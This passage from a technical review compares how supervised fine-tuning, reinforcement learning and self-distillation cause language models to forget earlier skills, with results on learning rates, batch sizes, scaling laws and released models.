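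Liang and colleagues prove that SFT and reinforcement learning push the scores for meaning in the same direction. If the model starts with no preference between wordings, reinforcement learning never creates one, while SFT does if the teacher has one. They show that SFT then causes errors on a task the model had mastered if the teacher's preference is stronger for one meaning than for the other and the new prompts are not centred on zero. In simulations of eight tasks in a row, reinforcement learning forgot less than SFT at every learning rate they tried. The difference disappeared when they averaged out sampling noise and gave the teachers no preferences.

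The proof covers only a limited period of training, and the errors shrink back to zero with enough further SFT in small steps. It also starts from a model unlike any pretrained one, since pretrained models give some wordings much higher probability than others. Reinforcement learning can widen these differences because it favours the most likely right answer. The tests did not use a language model, so for now this is only a possible mechanism for the damage that outside answers do.

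### Skipping questions that teach nothing

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, attribute the reduced forgetting to how reinforcement learning selects its updates. GRPO's rewards produce no update when all the sampled answers to a question score the same, whereas SFT pushes the model towards the reference answer even when the question is far too hard for it. The four-objective test on chemistry questions had already provided evidence against a different explanation, that models retain more because they learn from their wrong answers.

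Lai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen vision-language model on seven tasks, one after another. The table gives the model's final average score on those tasks and its scores on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, when prompted to reason first and when prompted to answer directly. ReMax and RLOO are other reinforcement learning methods that differ from GRPO mainly in the baseline they compare each reward with.

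| Training | Seven tasks | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | MMLU-Pro, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | 47.5 | 40.0 |
| SFT, one task after another | 54.0 | 30.6 | 30.1 |
| SFT, all tasks mixed | 62.9 | 33.2 | 32.9 |
| ReMax | 53.9 | 35.4 | 41.0 |
| RLOO | 59.6 | 45.1 | 39.7 |
| GRPO | 60.0 | 48.3 | 42.2 |

ReMax trained the model on its own answers, but the model's score with reasoning prompts still fell by 12 points. Its score with direct prompts rose by one point, so the model had probably become worse at reasoning aloud without losing the knowledge. SFT lowered both scores, which makes it more likely that the model lost knowledge, though a change in answer format could also affect both.

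The evidence for selective updates is weak. When Lai and colleagues removed the questions that the model never answered correctly, which should produce almost no updates, average forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points. Some of those questions may have become useful later in training. Lai and colleagues also used a learning rate ten times higher for SFT than for reinforcement learning, so the choice of method doesn't fully explain the gap between the two. On questions about medical images, GRPO reached only 41.3%, compared with 62.2% for SFT, so in that task it changed the model less partly because it learned less.

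In Chen and colleagues' results, REINFORCE forgot almost as little as GRPO in most rows, which suggests that GRPO's way of scoring answers is not essential to limiting forgetting. But REINFORCE also makes no update when every answer is wrong, so it shares part of the selectivity that Lai and colleagues describe. It also gained much less than GRPO on Countdown. In the Llama runs on IFEval, the two methods gained about equally, but REINFORCE forgot twice as much.

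### A model as its own teacher

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and often a developer has only example answers. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, found a way to train on the model's own outputs in that case. Their method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), uses one model in two roles:

1. The student sees only the question and writes an answer.
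2. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the student, sees the question and an example answer. At each token of the student's answer, it gives its own probabilities for what should come next.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The example thus influences the training without the student having to copy its wording. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of a set of tool-use problems without help and 100% when its prompt included an example answer to each. With the examples in the prompt, its KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained with SFT on the same examples.

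Shenfeld and colleagues trained the model on science, tool use and medicine. SDFT reached higher accuracy than SFT on each and was the only method they tested that did not significantly lower the average on six older benchmarks. SDFT also helped preserve behavior that was missing from the training examples. The researchers trained Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter "Think" model on medical answers that contained no reasoning. SFT reduced its average response length from 4,612 tokens to 3,273 and its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. After SDFT, responses averaged 4,180 tokens and accuracy was 43.7%.

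The theory behind SDFT calls for reverse KL, but forward KL worked best in practice. The student model generated the training text in both cases, and it kept its older skills even with forward KL, which Chen and colleagues associate with forgetting. This suggests that the direction of KL does not fully explain forgetting. A good teacher was not sufficient either, since distilling from a fixed set of the teacher's answers worked less well on tool use than training on the student's own answers.

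Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) takes about four times as long as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and needs a model that learns well from examples in its prompt. On science questions, SDFT did worse than SFT for a model with 3 billion parameters, but it did better by four points at 7 billion and by seven points at 14 billion. The student model also copies odd patterns from the teacher's answers, such as opening with "Based on the text..." when it was given no text to refer to.

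### When self-distillation forgets more

Such habits can accumulate. *Denser ≠ Better* compares self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO) with GRPO by training a model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. SDPO is a close relative of SDFT in which the teacher receives feedback or a correct solution.

SDPO learned faster at first. After the mathematics stage, its accuracy on competition problems had risen from 32.7% to 56.4%, compared with 44.7% for GRPO. By the end of the sequence, SDPO's mathematics accuracy had dropped to 34.4%, and its accuracy on tool use had fallen to 9.9%, compared with 48.9% for the original model. GRPO finished above the original model in every category. A version of SDPO whose teacher followed the student more quickly collapsed after the third stage and scored close to zero from then on.

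The paper's explanation is that GRPO gives one score to a whole answer, while SDPO sets a target for every token. If the teacher favours a certain layout or line of reasoning, the student copies it at each step. The teacher is then updated from the student, which strengthens the preference. Updating the teacher only every ten steps raised the average over five tests from 65.3% to 71.8% in the mathematics runs with the faster teacher, which supports this explanation. *iSDFT* (2026) identifies the same weakness in SDFT, which uses the teacher's probabilities as the entire target and so favours learning over retention as much as possible.

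The collapse does not overturn the results for SDFT, which used other tasks and a teacher with different information. But SDPO trained on the current model's own text throughout and still caused severe forgetting. Training on fresh outputs therefore does not guarantee retention, which also depends on what the training rewards in those outputs.

### From checkable rewards to preferences

Chen et al. and Lai et al. used rewards that a program could check. Some of their conclusions may not hold for alignment training, which often relies on a learned reward model instead.

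In RLHF, the KL penalty helps to stop a model from exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Zhao and colleagues point out that this danger disappears when a program can check the answer. Experiments with checkable answers in which the penalty made no difference are therefore a weak reason to drop it from preference training.

A learned reward also depends on style. Suppose a reward model scores two equally correct answers 1.0 and 0.8 because the first is more polite. By the formula for the ideal model, with β = 0.05, training should multiply the odds of the polite answer over the other by e⁴, or about 55. A checkable reward would not change those odds. If Liang and colleagues are right that learning style causes forgetting, RLHF loses the protection from forgetting that their theory predicts for reinforcement learning, even though the model still trains on its own outputs.

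Earlier results fit this concern, since InstructGPT and the models trained by Lin and colleagues both lost skills while training on their own answers. Neither experiment included SFT on outside answers that people liked equally well, so RLHF may still cause less forgetting than imitation would. Researchers could test this by keeping one reward model fixed and training on high-scoring answers from the current model, the original model or another model, then comparing retention once all three runs reach the same reward.

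## Learning rate and batch size

*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that SFT lowered models' general ability by 33.2 points on average. A loss this large can come from the method itself or from overly aggressive training settings. Joshi and colleagues reran several experiments that had favoured on-policy training and found that SFT caused far less forgetting with a lower learning rate and smaller batches, even though the training answers still came from outside the model.

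### Step size and number of steps

The batch size is the number of examples whose gradients the optimizer averages for each step. With a fixed number of passes through the data, smaller batches mean more steps.

Most of these experiments use the Adam optimizer. Under Adam, a weight's steady movement grows with the learning rate times the number of steps, and its random movement grows with the learning rate times the square root of the number of steps. The table applies this to two passes through 4,000 examples.

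| | Harsher setting | Gentler setting |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Batch size | 64 | 16 |
| Steps | 125 | 500 |
| Steady movement | 0.0063 | 0.0050 |
| Random movement | 0.00056 | 0.00022 |

The gentler setting covers 80% of the steady distance with 40% of the random movement. Its actual advantage is probably smaller, because gradients from small batches are noisier, so a smaller share of each step is steady movement.

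### Similar gains, different losses

Joshi and colleagues used these two settings to revisit the tool-use experiment from the paper that introduced the self-distillation method SDFT. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for two passes and averaged the results over three runs.

| Training | Tool use | Average of six older tests | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | 65.0 | 73.3 | 71.8 |
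| SFT, harsher setting | 67.4 | 54.3 | 40.1 | 70.5 |
| SFT, gentler setting | 66.3 | 63.5 | 69.9 | 71.6 |
| SDFT | 67.4 | 64.4 | 69.1 | 71.6 |

Gentler SFT scored 1.03 points lower on tool use and 9.27 points higher on the older tests. The tool-use test has 97 questions, so 1.03 points is one question. A developer who looked only at the tool-use score would still have picked the harsher setting.

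They also reran four of Chen and colleagues' comparisons between SFT and GRPO. Each cell gives the gain on the new task, then the average drop on five other tasks.

| Model and new task | SFT, harsher | SFT, gentler | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 9.3 / 33.0 | 12.1 / −0.6 | 12.0 / 1.2 |
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 22.6 / 25.9 | 18.2 / 1.6 | 21.4 / 2.0 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 4.3 / 24.0 | 6.2 / 2.7 | 8.7 / 0.1 |
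| Llama 1B, IFEval | 26.3 / 20.8 | 24.6 / 3.9 | 21.6 / 0.3 |

With the 8-billion-parameter model on MMLU, gentler SFT matched GRPO and lost nothing on average. GRPO still did better elsewhere. It gained three points more than SFT on IFEval with the larger model, and it gained more and lost less on MMLU with the smaller one.

The higher learning rates come from Chen and colleagues' released training script, which sets 5 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT on the 8-billion-parameter model, whereas their paper gives 5 × 10⁻⁶. The script's value fits their published results better. In the rerun at that rate, the model lost 33.0 points after training on MMLU and 25.9 after training on IFEval, close to the published losses of 38.5 and 27.8. If the paper's value applies only to GRPO, the original comparison used a learning rate ten times higher for SFT than for GRPO, the same ratio as in Lai and colleagues' experiments.

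### Choosing settings for gain and retention

Joshi and colleagues propose choosing the settings that maximize

(change in new-task accuracy) + (change in average accuracy on older tasks)

In the tool-use experiment, the harsher setting scores 26.1 − 10.7 = 15.4 and the gentler one scores 25.1 − 1.4 = 23.7. The paper also tries a second rule, which picks the setting with the largest gain among those that keep forgetting within a set limit.

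To compare SFT and SDFT by these rules, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry, tool use and US bar exam questions. They tried 21 combinations of learning rate and batch size for SFT and twice as many for SDFT, and measured how well the model retained nine kinds of existing ability, including safety. The table gives the gain and the average loss at the settings the first rule selected.

| New task | SFT | SDFT |
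|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 / 1.4 | 37.0 / 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 / 2.8 | 28.5 / 2.1 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 / 9.9 | 26.7 / 5.4 |

SFT was competitive with SDFT on chemistry and tool use but clearly worse on the bar exam. With forgetting limited to three points, SFT gained 7.3 points on the bar exam, while SDFT gained 18.5. Results were similar with a 14-billion-parameter model.

SDFT tolerated a wider range of learning rates than SFT before forgetting became severe, and it usually forgot less beyond that point. It still needed tuning for retention. Choosing SDFT's settings for the bar exam by new-task accuracy alone increased the gain by 0.1 points and forgetting by 3.1 points. For SFT on chemistry, the same approach increased the gain by 2.2 points and forgetting by 7.1 points.

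The first rule gives all older abilities equal weight. The 1.4-point loss from SFT on chemistry combines a 9-point drop on IFEval with a 6-point rise in programming. In the bar exam experiments, the selected SFT run lowered the score for refusing harmful prompts from 77.2 to 65.2, and SDFT lowered it to 70.9. A developer who cares most about safety would have to give safety more than one-ninth of the weight in the average.

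Testing every ability at every setting takes a lot of compute, but three tests (MMLU, MATH and a test of refusals) led to the same choices of settings as all nine. A search that began with the smallest batches needed four training runs instead of 21. It found the best SFT setting on two tasks, but on the bar exam it chose a setting that scored 2.7 points below the best. The loss on the new task did not reveal severe forgetting, so a developer has to test at least some older abilities directly.

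A lower learning rate and smaller batches also protected a task that the model had only just learned. Joshi and colleagues trained the model on chemistry and then on tool use, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 32. SFT reached 64.3% on tool use, but the model's chemistry score collapsed. When they changed only the tool-use stage, to a rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 16, the model learned tool use and kept its chemistry and general abilities about as well as with SDFT. In the first run, the collapse began early in the tool-use stage, so training for fewer passes would not have prevented it.

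### Small rates and improbable tokens

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* that a lower learning rate can preserve much more accuracy on general tests than it loses on the fine-tuning task. They trained three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on medical calculations, such as working out a patient's stroke-risk score from a short note. Cutting the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁶ lowered average accuracy on the calculations from 55.8% to 53.4%, but raised the average on general tests from 38.1% to 69.2%.

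Joshi and colleagues found that a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, which did so much damage here, did little damage to Llama 8B on IFEval. A rate that is safe for one model and dataset can evidently be harmful for another.

Lin, Wang and colleagues derive a limit on how much the loss on old data can rise when training improves the new task by a fixed amount Δ:

rise in old loss ≤ k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ

Here λ is the size of each change to the model's output distribution, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the model and data. A smaller learning rate reduces λ, which shrinks the second term but not the first, so the bound permits some forgetting however small the steps are.

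They also show that, for a given tolerance of forgetting, the largest safe step is proportional to 1/√s, where s is the average number of improbable tokens in a training answer. If answers contain four times as many such tokens on average, the largest safe step is half as large. In the medical data, the improbable tokens included unfamiliar conversion factors, while the models already predicted most of the other tokens with confidence.

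An experiment on matching products to search queries fits this result. Models trained on answers that included reasoning needed a low learning rate to keep their general abilities, but when the answers contained only a label, a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ worked about as well as 1 × 10⁻⁶.

The same reasoning could explain why SDFT tolerates higher learning rates. Text sampled from a model contains few tokens to which the model assigns low probability, whereas an outside answer may contain many. On-policy training would then permit larger steps, and SFT could compensate with smaller ones. Neither group tested this by counting low-probability tokens in both kinds of data.

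### A rate that follows the loss

A fixed low rate slows training even after the new material has become easy. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, instead lower the rate when the loss on recent batches is high and raise it as the loss falls. They justify this with a bound on the forgetting from one step, which they derive as follows:

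1. A step changes the log-probability of an old answer by at most the learning rate η times the length of that answer's gradient times the length of the new batch's gradient, plus a smaller term in η².
2. If the network's inputs, weights and derivatives stay within fixed limits, so does the length of the old answer's gradient.
3. The new batch's gradient depends on the gap between the model's probabilities and the target's. Pinsker's inequality limits that gap by the square root of a KL divergence, which is never larger than the batch loss L. The gradient's length is therefore at most a constant times √L.

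Together these give

rise in old loss ≤ C₁η√L + C₂η²L

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. Setting η = κ/√L, for a chosen constant κ, holds the first term steady. The rate is then κ/2 when the loss is 4, κ when it is 1 and 2κ when it is 0.25. In practice, they average the loss over recent batches and cap the rate at 5 × 10⁻⁵.

They tested the schedule on chemistry questions, invented facts about authors, and instructions in Galician, a language with little pretraining text. Each cell below gives the score on the new task, then the average change on four general tests. The Galician score is how often a judge preferred the trained model's language to the original model's, with ties counted.

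| Model and new task | Ordinary SFT | SFT, small fixed rate | SFT, loss-adaptive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, facts | 83.5 / −9.6 | 65.8 / −1.5 | 83.3 / +0.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, facts | 83.3 / −9.0 | 69.5 / −1.4 | 84.3 / −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, chemistry | 62.5 / −10.9 | 56.7 / +0.6 | 65.0 / −1.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, chemistry | 55.8 / −9.6 | 51.7 / −0.1 | 56.7 / +1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, Galician | 89.0 / −14.3 | 77.5 / −0.7 | 90.0 / −2.4 |
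| Llama-3-8B, Galician | 97.0 / −8.5 | 94.0 / −1.8 | 98.5 / −0.5 |

The small fixed learning rate protected general abilities but reduced the gain from fine-tuning in every case, most of all for new facts. Qwen3-4B started at 53.5% on the author questions, and the small rate produced only about 40% of the improvement from ordinary SFT. On chemistry, it produced more than 80%.

The adaptive schedule reached the full gain with little average loss, even though the training answers came from outside the model. The reason it works is less certain, because the proof covers plain gradient descent, in which a larger gradient produces a larger step, while the experiments used a version of Adam. Adam rescales gradients, so a batch with a high loss does not necessarily move the weights further. The bound also describes the worst case and does not account for whether the old and new gradients conflict.

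### Lost knowledge or changed answers?

High learning rates lower scores mostly on tests that require a written answer. At the highest rate that Joshi and colleagues tried, scores on these tests fell by 20 to 49 points, compared with 3 to 8 points on tests with fixed options. After SFT on the bar exam at the selected setting, the MATH score fell from 72.3 to 52.9, while the MMLU score barely changed. The general tests in Lin, Wang and colleagues' main comparison also all require written answers, so part of the 31-point difference between their two rates may reflect changes in how the models responded rather than lost knowledge.

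Prashant and colleagues found direct signs of such a change in Qwen3-4B, whose IFEval responses were about two-thirds shorter after ordinary SFT on the invented facts. But the model also lost 19.6 points on MMLU, twice as many as on IFEval, so shorter writing cannot account for all the damage. Llama-3-8B instead lost more on IFEval (21.7 points) than on MMLU (3.6 points).

### Why some low-rate runs fell short

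Chen and colleagues trained models on answers that the models had written before training, at learning rates of 1 × 10⁻⁴ and 1 × 10⁻⁵. The lower rate reduced forgetting, but the models trained at that rate did not reach the same accuracy on the new task, even after ten passes instead of two.

Batch size could explain part of the disagreement. Joshi and colleagues cut both the learning rate and the batch size, and so took many more steps. The conflicting results came from lowering the learning rate with no reported change in batch size, which was 64 or 128. The table compares several gentler runs with their harsher counterparts.

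| Gentler run | Learning rate | Number of steps | Rate × steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joshi, Llama 8B and 1B, MMLU | 1/5 | 8 times | 1.6 |
| Joshi, tool use | 1/5 | 4 times | 0.8 |
| Joshi, Llama 8B, IFEval | 1/10 | 4 times | 0.4 |
| Joshi, tool use after chemistry | 1/5 | 2 times | 0.4 |
| Chen, ten passes | 1/10 | 5 times | 0.5 |
| Chen, two passes | 1/10 | the same | 0.1 |

By this rough measure, even the ten-pass run covered only half the steady distance of the run it was meant to match. Two of the runs by Joshi and colleagues have a similarly low figure. In one, Llama 8B fell 4.4 points short on IFEval, but in the other, the model trained on tool use after chemistry still learned tool use. Their separate chemistry runs are closer to what Chen and colleagues found, since a third pass at a low rate added little and did not match two passes at a higher rate.

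Random movement explains at most part of why the gentler runs forgot less. If it were the main cause, the weights should have ended up further from their starting values in the runs with severe forgetting, but Joshi and colleagues saw no noticeable difference.

The tasks also differ, since a model that already knows some chemistry may only need to apply it more reliably, but it has to store each fact about an invented author from scratch. The comparison also depends on how the small rate was selected. Prashant and colleagues chose the largest rate that kept average forgetting below two points. Under the rule that adds gain and retention, even ordinary SFT would have ranked higher on the invented facts, with a total of 20.4 for Qwen3-4B against 10.8 for the small rate. Some rate in between might have beaten both, but they do not report those runs.

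### Whether on-policy data is the cause

Both the gentler settings and the adaptive schedule let models learn from outside answers with little average forgetting. On-policy data is therefore not necessary for retention, at least on these tasks, but it may still help. SDFT did better at high learning rates and on the bar exam, and GRPO did better than tuned SFT on MMLU with the 1-billion-parameter Llama. Chen and colleagues also found that fresh answers reduced forgetting when used for SFT, and a change of method cannot explain that improvement because the method stayed the same.

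One earlier result is harder to attribute to poor settings. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared each method's best runs, and SFT still forgot more than GRPO, especially in mathematics. Joshi and colleagues did not rerun the mathematics task. They did rerun the chemistry and tool-use experiments from the later SDFT paper, but had difficulty reproducing as much forgetting from SFT as it reported, and they do not know why.

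Researchers could settle the question by training one model on the same prompts with outside answers, its own stored answers and its own fresh answers, using the same SFT loss. Each kind of answer would need its own search over learning rate, batch size and number of steps, with the adaptive schedule as an option. The tasks should include mathematics and new facts, where it is least clear that low learning rates are enough. If fresh answers still gave better retention at every level of improvement on the new task, the source of the answers would matter apart from the training settings. If the best runs were equally good but fresh answers worked over a wider range of settings, on-policy data would mainly make forgetting easier to avoid.

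## Amount of data, model size and number of training stages

Several research groups have looked for scaling laws, formulas that use the amount of fine-tuning and the size of the model to predict how much it forgets.

Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, trained Llama 2 7B chat with LoRA on either general instructions or 100 news articles that appeared after the model's release. The runs differed in how many weights they trained. To measure forgetting, Kalajdzievski gave each model Wikipedia text and calculated its loss, counting the token that the original model would have predicted as the right one. This measure rose in a straight line as the fine-tuning loss fell:

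forgetting = s − c · (fine-tuning loss)

The slope c was 1.06 for the news and 1.73 for the instructions, so lowering the fine-tuning loss by 0.1 added about 0.11 or 0.17 to forgetting. The line explained 97% of the variation for the news and 95% for the instructions. Written in terms of the amount of training, the relationship is a shifted power law:

forgetting = S − C · [(a/P)^α + (b/N)^β]^ρ

P is the number of weights trained, N is the number of update steps, and the other letters are fitted constants. Both fractions shrink as P and N increase, so forgetting rises, but more and more slowly. P includes only the weights that LoRA adds, so the formula does not describe the effect of using a larger model.

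Kalajdzievski concluded that stopping early or training fewer weights reduces forgetting only by reducing what the model learns. This is too pessimistic as a general rule, because Joshi and colleagues kept most of the gain from fine-tuning and avoided most of the forgetting by changing the learning rate and batch size. Kalajdzievski varied only the number of trained weights and steps on each dataset, so the tradeoff may hold only for one training recipe.

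The instruction data also weakened refusals, although it was not designed to. The original model refused 32 of 50 harmful requests. It refused 24 after training on the news and 16 after training on the instructions.

### More data and larger models

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, varied the size of the model itself. They pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text, using between 300,000 and 30 million tokens. For each run, they took the model at the point where it best predicted new text of the same kind, and measured how much its loss on pretraining text had risen. When the fine-tuning data contained no pretraining text, their formula is

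rise in pretraining loss = A · D^β / N^α + E

where D is the number of different fine-tuning tokens and N is the number of parameters. The constants depend on the kind of text. For scientific papers from arXiv, A is 1,523, α is 0.74, β is 0.30 and E is 0.06, which gives these values:

| Model size | Rise after 300,000 tokens | Rise after 30 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 41 million parameters | 0.22 | 0.68 |
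| 1.27 billion parameters | 0.07 | 0.11 |

Ten times as much data doubles the first term of the formula, because 10^0.30 is about 2. Using ten times as many parameters divides it by 5.5. The term also depends on the kind of text. For the smallest model and 30 million tokens, it is 0.12 for English Wikipedia, 0.62 for arXiv and 1.76 for a set of mathematics exercises that differs greatly from the pretraining text. Drawing 1% of the training mix from pretraining text cuts the arXiv term to about a quarter of its value.

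The constant E accounts for more than half of the largest model's rise, even after 30 million tokens. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate. Pretraining ends with a very low rate, and restarting at a higher one undoes some of the benefit whatever the new data contain, even if they are more pretraining text.

The effect of D is partly an effect of training time, since a model with more data trains for longer before it starts to overfit. The formula's average error of 0.49% is a share of the total loss, so it can be larger than the formula's first term. If the total loss is 3, the error is about 0.015, while the first term for the largest model and 300,000 arXiv tokens is only 0.012. The formula is therefore most informative about small models and large amounts of data, whereas alignment fine-tuning usually involves much larger models.

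### Longer pretraining

Bethune and colleagues gave their larger models more pretraining text, at roughly 100 tokens per parameter, so they did not test what happens when a model of fixed size trains for longer. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) tested this with checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B. The base model kept improving as pretraining went on. After instruction tuning, however, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard tests than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and was only about as good as one pretrained on 1.5 trillion.

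To find out why, the researchers pretrained models with 15 to 90 million parameters for different lengths of time and added the same amount of random noise to their weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged its predictions of web text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage to models that had trained longer. Longer pretraining therefore improves a model but also makes it easier to damage, and beyond some point the extra damage outweighs the improvement.

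They explain this with a two-layer linear network, which learns the features of its data one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ reduces the network's error by σ², but it also gives noise in the weights another way to affect the output. This adds about 2dγ²σ to the error, where d is the width of the network and γ is the size of the noise. If 2dγ² is 1, learning a feature of strength 3 removes 9 units of error and adds 3, while learning one of strength 0.5 removes 0.25 and adds 0.5. Only weak features are left to learn late in pretraining, so further training increases the error caused by changes to the weights more than it reduces the error on the task.

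For each checkpoint, Springer and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave the best result on the new task, without regard to retention. They expect a lower rate to delay the problem but also to somewhat reduce what the model learns.

They did not find the effect in 7-billion-parameter models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B. If this ratio determines fragility, the threshold of 2.5 trillion tokens they found for OLMo-1B would correspond to about 17.5 trillion for a 7-billion-parameter model, more than the 15 trillion used to train Llama-3-8B. This is an extrapolation from one model, but it fits the finding by Marek and colleagues that a small model has little spare capacity after very long pretraining.

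### What released models lost

The scaling laws come from experiments designed to study forgetting. Harmon and colleagues instead compared almost 30 released models with the models they came from, question by question, with a correction for guessing. The table shows the effect of instruction tuning on four Qwen2.5 base models. Each cell gives the percentage of answers that changed from right to wrong, then the percentage that changed from wrong to right.

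| Group of tests | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 11.7 / 7.9 | 16.5 / 5.2 | 14.0 / 5.3 | 15.2 / 3.0 |
| Knowledge | 6.8 / 13.3 | 15.0 / 7.5 | 23.4 / 5.1 | 15.3 / 7.7 |
| Liberal arts | 8.7 / 7.2 | 6.6 / 5.7 | 5.3 / 5.6 | 5.3 / 4.6 |
| Science and technology | 6.5 / 11.4 | 5.4 / 11.9 | 4.5 / 10.4 | 4.4 / 9.5 |
| Mathematics | 7.7 / 18.9 | 4.2 / 19.0 | 6.2 / 17.8 | 4.5 / 15.9 |
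| All eight groups | 8.5 / 10.5 | 8.2 / 11.0 | 8.0 / 8.9 | 6.7 / 8.2 |

Harmon and colleagues describe the forgetting as low to moderate, with spikes in the culture and knowledge groups. Larger models forgot less overall, but not in those two groups.

The group names "culture" and "knowledge" are misleading, though. "Culture" consists of two small tests, one on sports and one on recommending films. "Knowledge" includes counting objects, answering questions about short stories, and two sets of general-knowledge questions. Liberal arts and science cover more than 40 school and university subjects, so they are a better test of factual knowledge. In liberal arts, gains made up for most or all of the losses, and in science, gains clearly exceeded losses.

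The base and tuned models also received different prompts. Base models saw worked examples that taught them the answer format, while tuned models saw none, which may account for some of the losses. On MMLU, which supplies most of the mathematics tests, only the tuned models reasoned before answering, which probably accounts for some of their large gain in mathematics.

Reasoning training that started from a base model produced even larger gains. QwQ-32B lost 1.5% of the mathematics questions and gained 22.5%. When reasoning training followed instruction tuning and used little data, total forgetting fell as model size increased, from 7.7% in the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 model to 3.9% in the 32-billion-parameter one.

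Training on larger amounts of reasoning data after instruction tuning had no consistent effect on forgetting. OpenThinker2-32B lost 2.9% of the questions and OpenThinker-7B lost 12.6%, while two models trained on code lost 14.9% and 17.7%, partly because they gave answers in the wrong format. The mathematics model OpenMath2 lost the most, 28.8%, but its starting scores match those of the Llama 3.1 base model, so this comparison probably includes no earlier instruction tuning. Harmon and colleagues suggest that a broad mix of subjects limits forgetting, but found no single factor that explained all the results.

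Averaging weights was the best remedy in Lin and colleagues' RLHF experiments, but it was unreliable for OpenThinker3-7B. When Harmon and colleagues averaged that model with the instruct model it came from, the result often repeated words without reaching an answer. They suspect that the two models' weights had moved too far apart.

### Why some studies find much larger losses

*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports an average loss of 33.2 points, which seems to contradict these figures. The average covers 19 models, eight trained on mathematics, eight on coding and three on estimating the nutrients in a meal. The table shows some of the general scores included in the average.

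| Training | General test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | IFEval | 71.3 | 52.7 |
| Mathematics | School problems in several languages | 90.6 | 50.2 |
| Coding | Questions about an English passage | 86.1 | 62.5 |
| Coding | Questions in a conversation about a passage | 95.9 | 62.2 |
| Nutrition | Answering in the user's language | 77.3 | 1.9 |
| Nutrition | Recognizing that a prompt is not about food | 98.8 | 22.6 |

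The two nutrition tests account for about 40% of the total loss. Without them, the average loss falls from 33.2 points to 23.7. A model trained only on meals assigned carbohydrates to the prompt "Hello, world!", which suggests that it had inferred the wrong task. The mathematics models had just improved from 11.3% to 56.0% on competition problems, so they are unlikely to have forgotten how to solve school problems. Their scores on school problems more plausibly dropped because the form or language of their answers changed.

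None of the general tests mainly measures recall of facts without a passage to read, so they are a poor guide to how much pretrained knowledge the models lost. A user would still notice the damage, though. The choice of test can also greatly affect the measured loss. One of the coding models, OCR-Nemotron-1.1-14B, lost 73.4 points on the conversational questions, while what appears to be a closely related model lost 14.9% of Harmon and colleagues' multiple-choice questions.

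In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) disagree with Harmon and colleagues about model size. They trained BLOOMZ models on five narrow tasks in a row, including simplifying text and writing headlines. Averaged over the five stages, MMLU scores fell by 9.5% of their original value in the 1.1-billion-parameter model and by 18.4% in the 7.1-billion-parameter one.

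However, the smaller model started at 27.2% and the larger one at 33.1%, on a test where guessing gives 25%. Both ended close to 25%, so the larger model lost more because it started higher, as Yun Luo and colleagues suggest.

Their reading-comprehension test, which also has four options, leaves more room for comparison. The smaller model's score fell from 36.8% to 27.3% and the larger model's from 48.8% to 33.1%. After Harmon and colleagues' correction for guessing, the smaller model kept about a fifth of its original score and the larger one about a third. By that measure the larger model forgot less, as in the other studies.

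### Whether losses add up across stages

Forgetting does not necessarily add up across training stages. Suppose instruction tuning turns a model's answers from right to wrong on 8% of questions, and later training does the same on 4%. The final model could have lost the base model's right answers on 12% of questions. It could also have lost none of them, if later training restored the first 8% and damaged only answers that instruction tuning had corrected.

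Harmon and colleagues' tables include one such sequence, from Qwen2.5 base models to instruct models, then to the s1.1 reasoning models. Each cell below gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly at each of these three stages, after the correction for guessing.

| Group of tests | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 58.4 → 52.5 → 59.3 | 76.9 → 57.9 → 69.0 | 69.4 → 61.3 → 71.2 |
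| Culture | 64.8 → 45.3 → 35.0 | 76.4 → 63.7 → 54.2 | 78.9 → 62.1 → 56.7 |
| Liberal arts | 74.2 → 73.0 → 71.5 | 78.6 → 78.9 → 78.9 | 81.9 → 80.9 → 82.4 |

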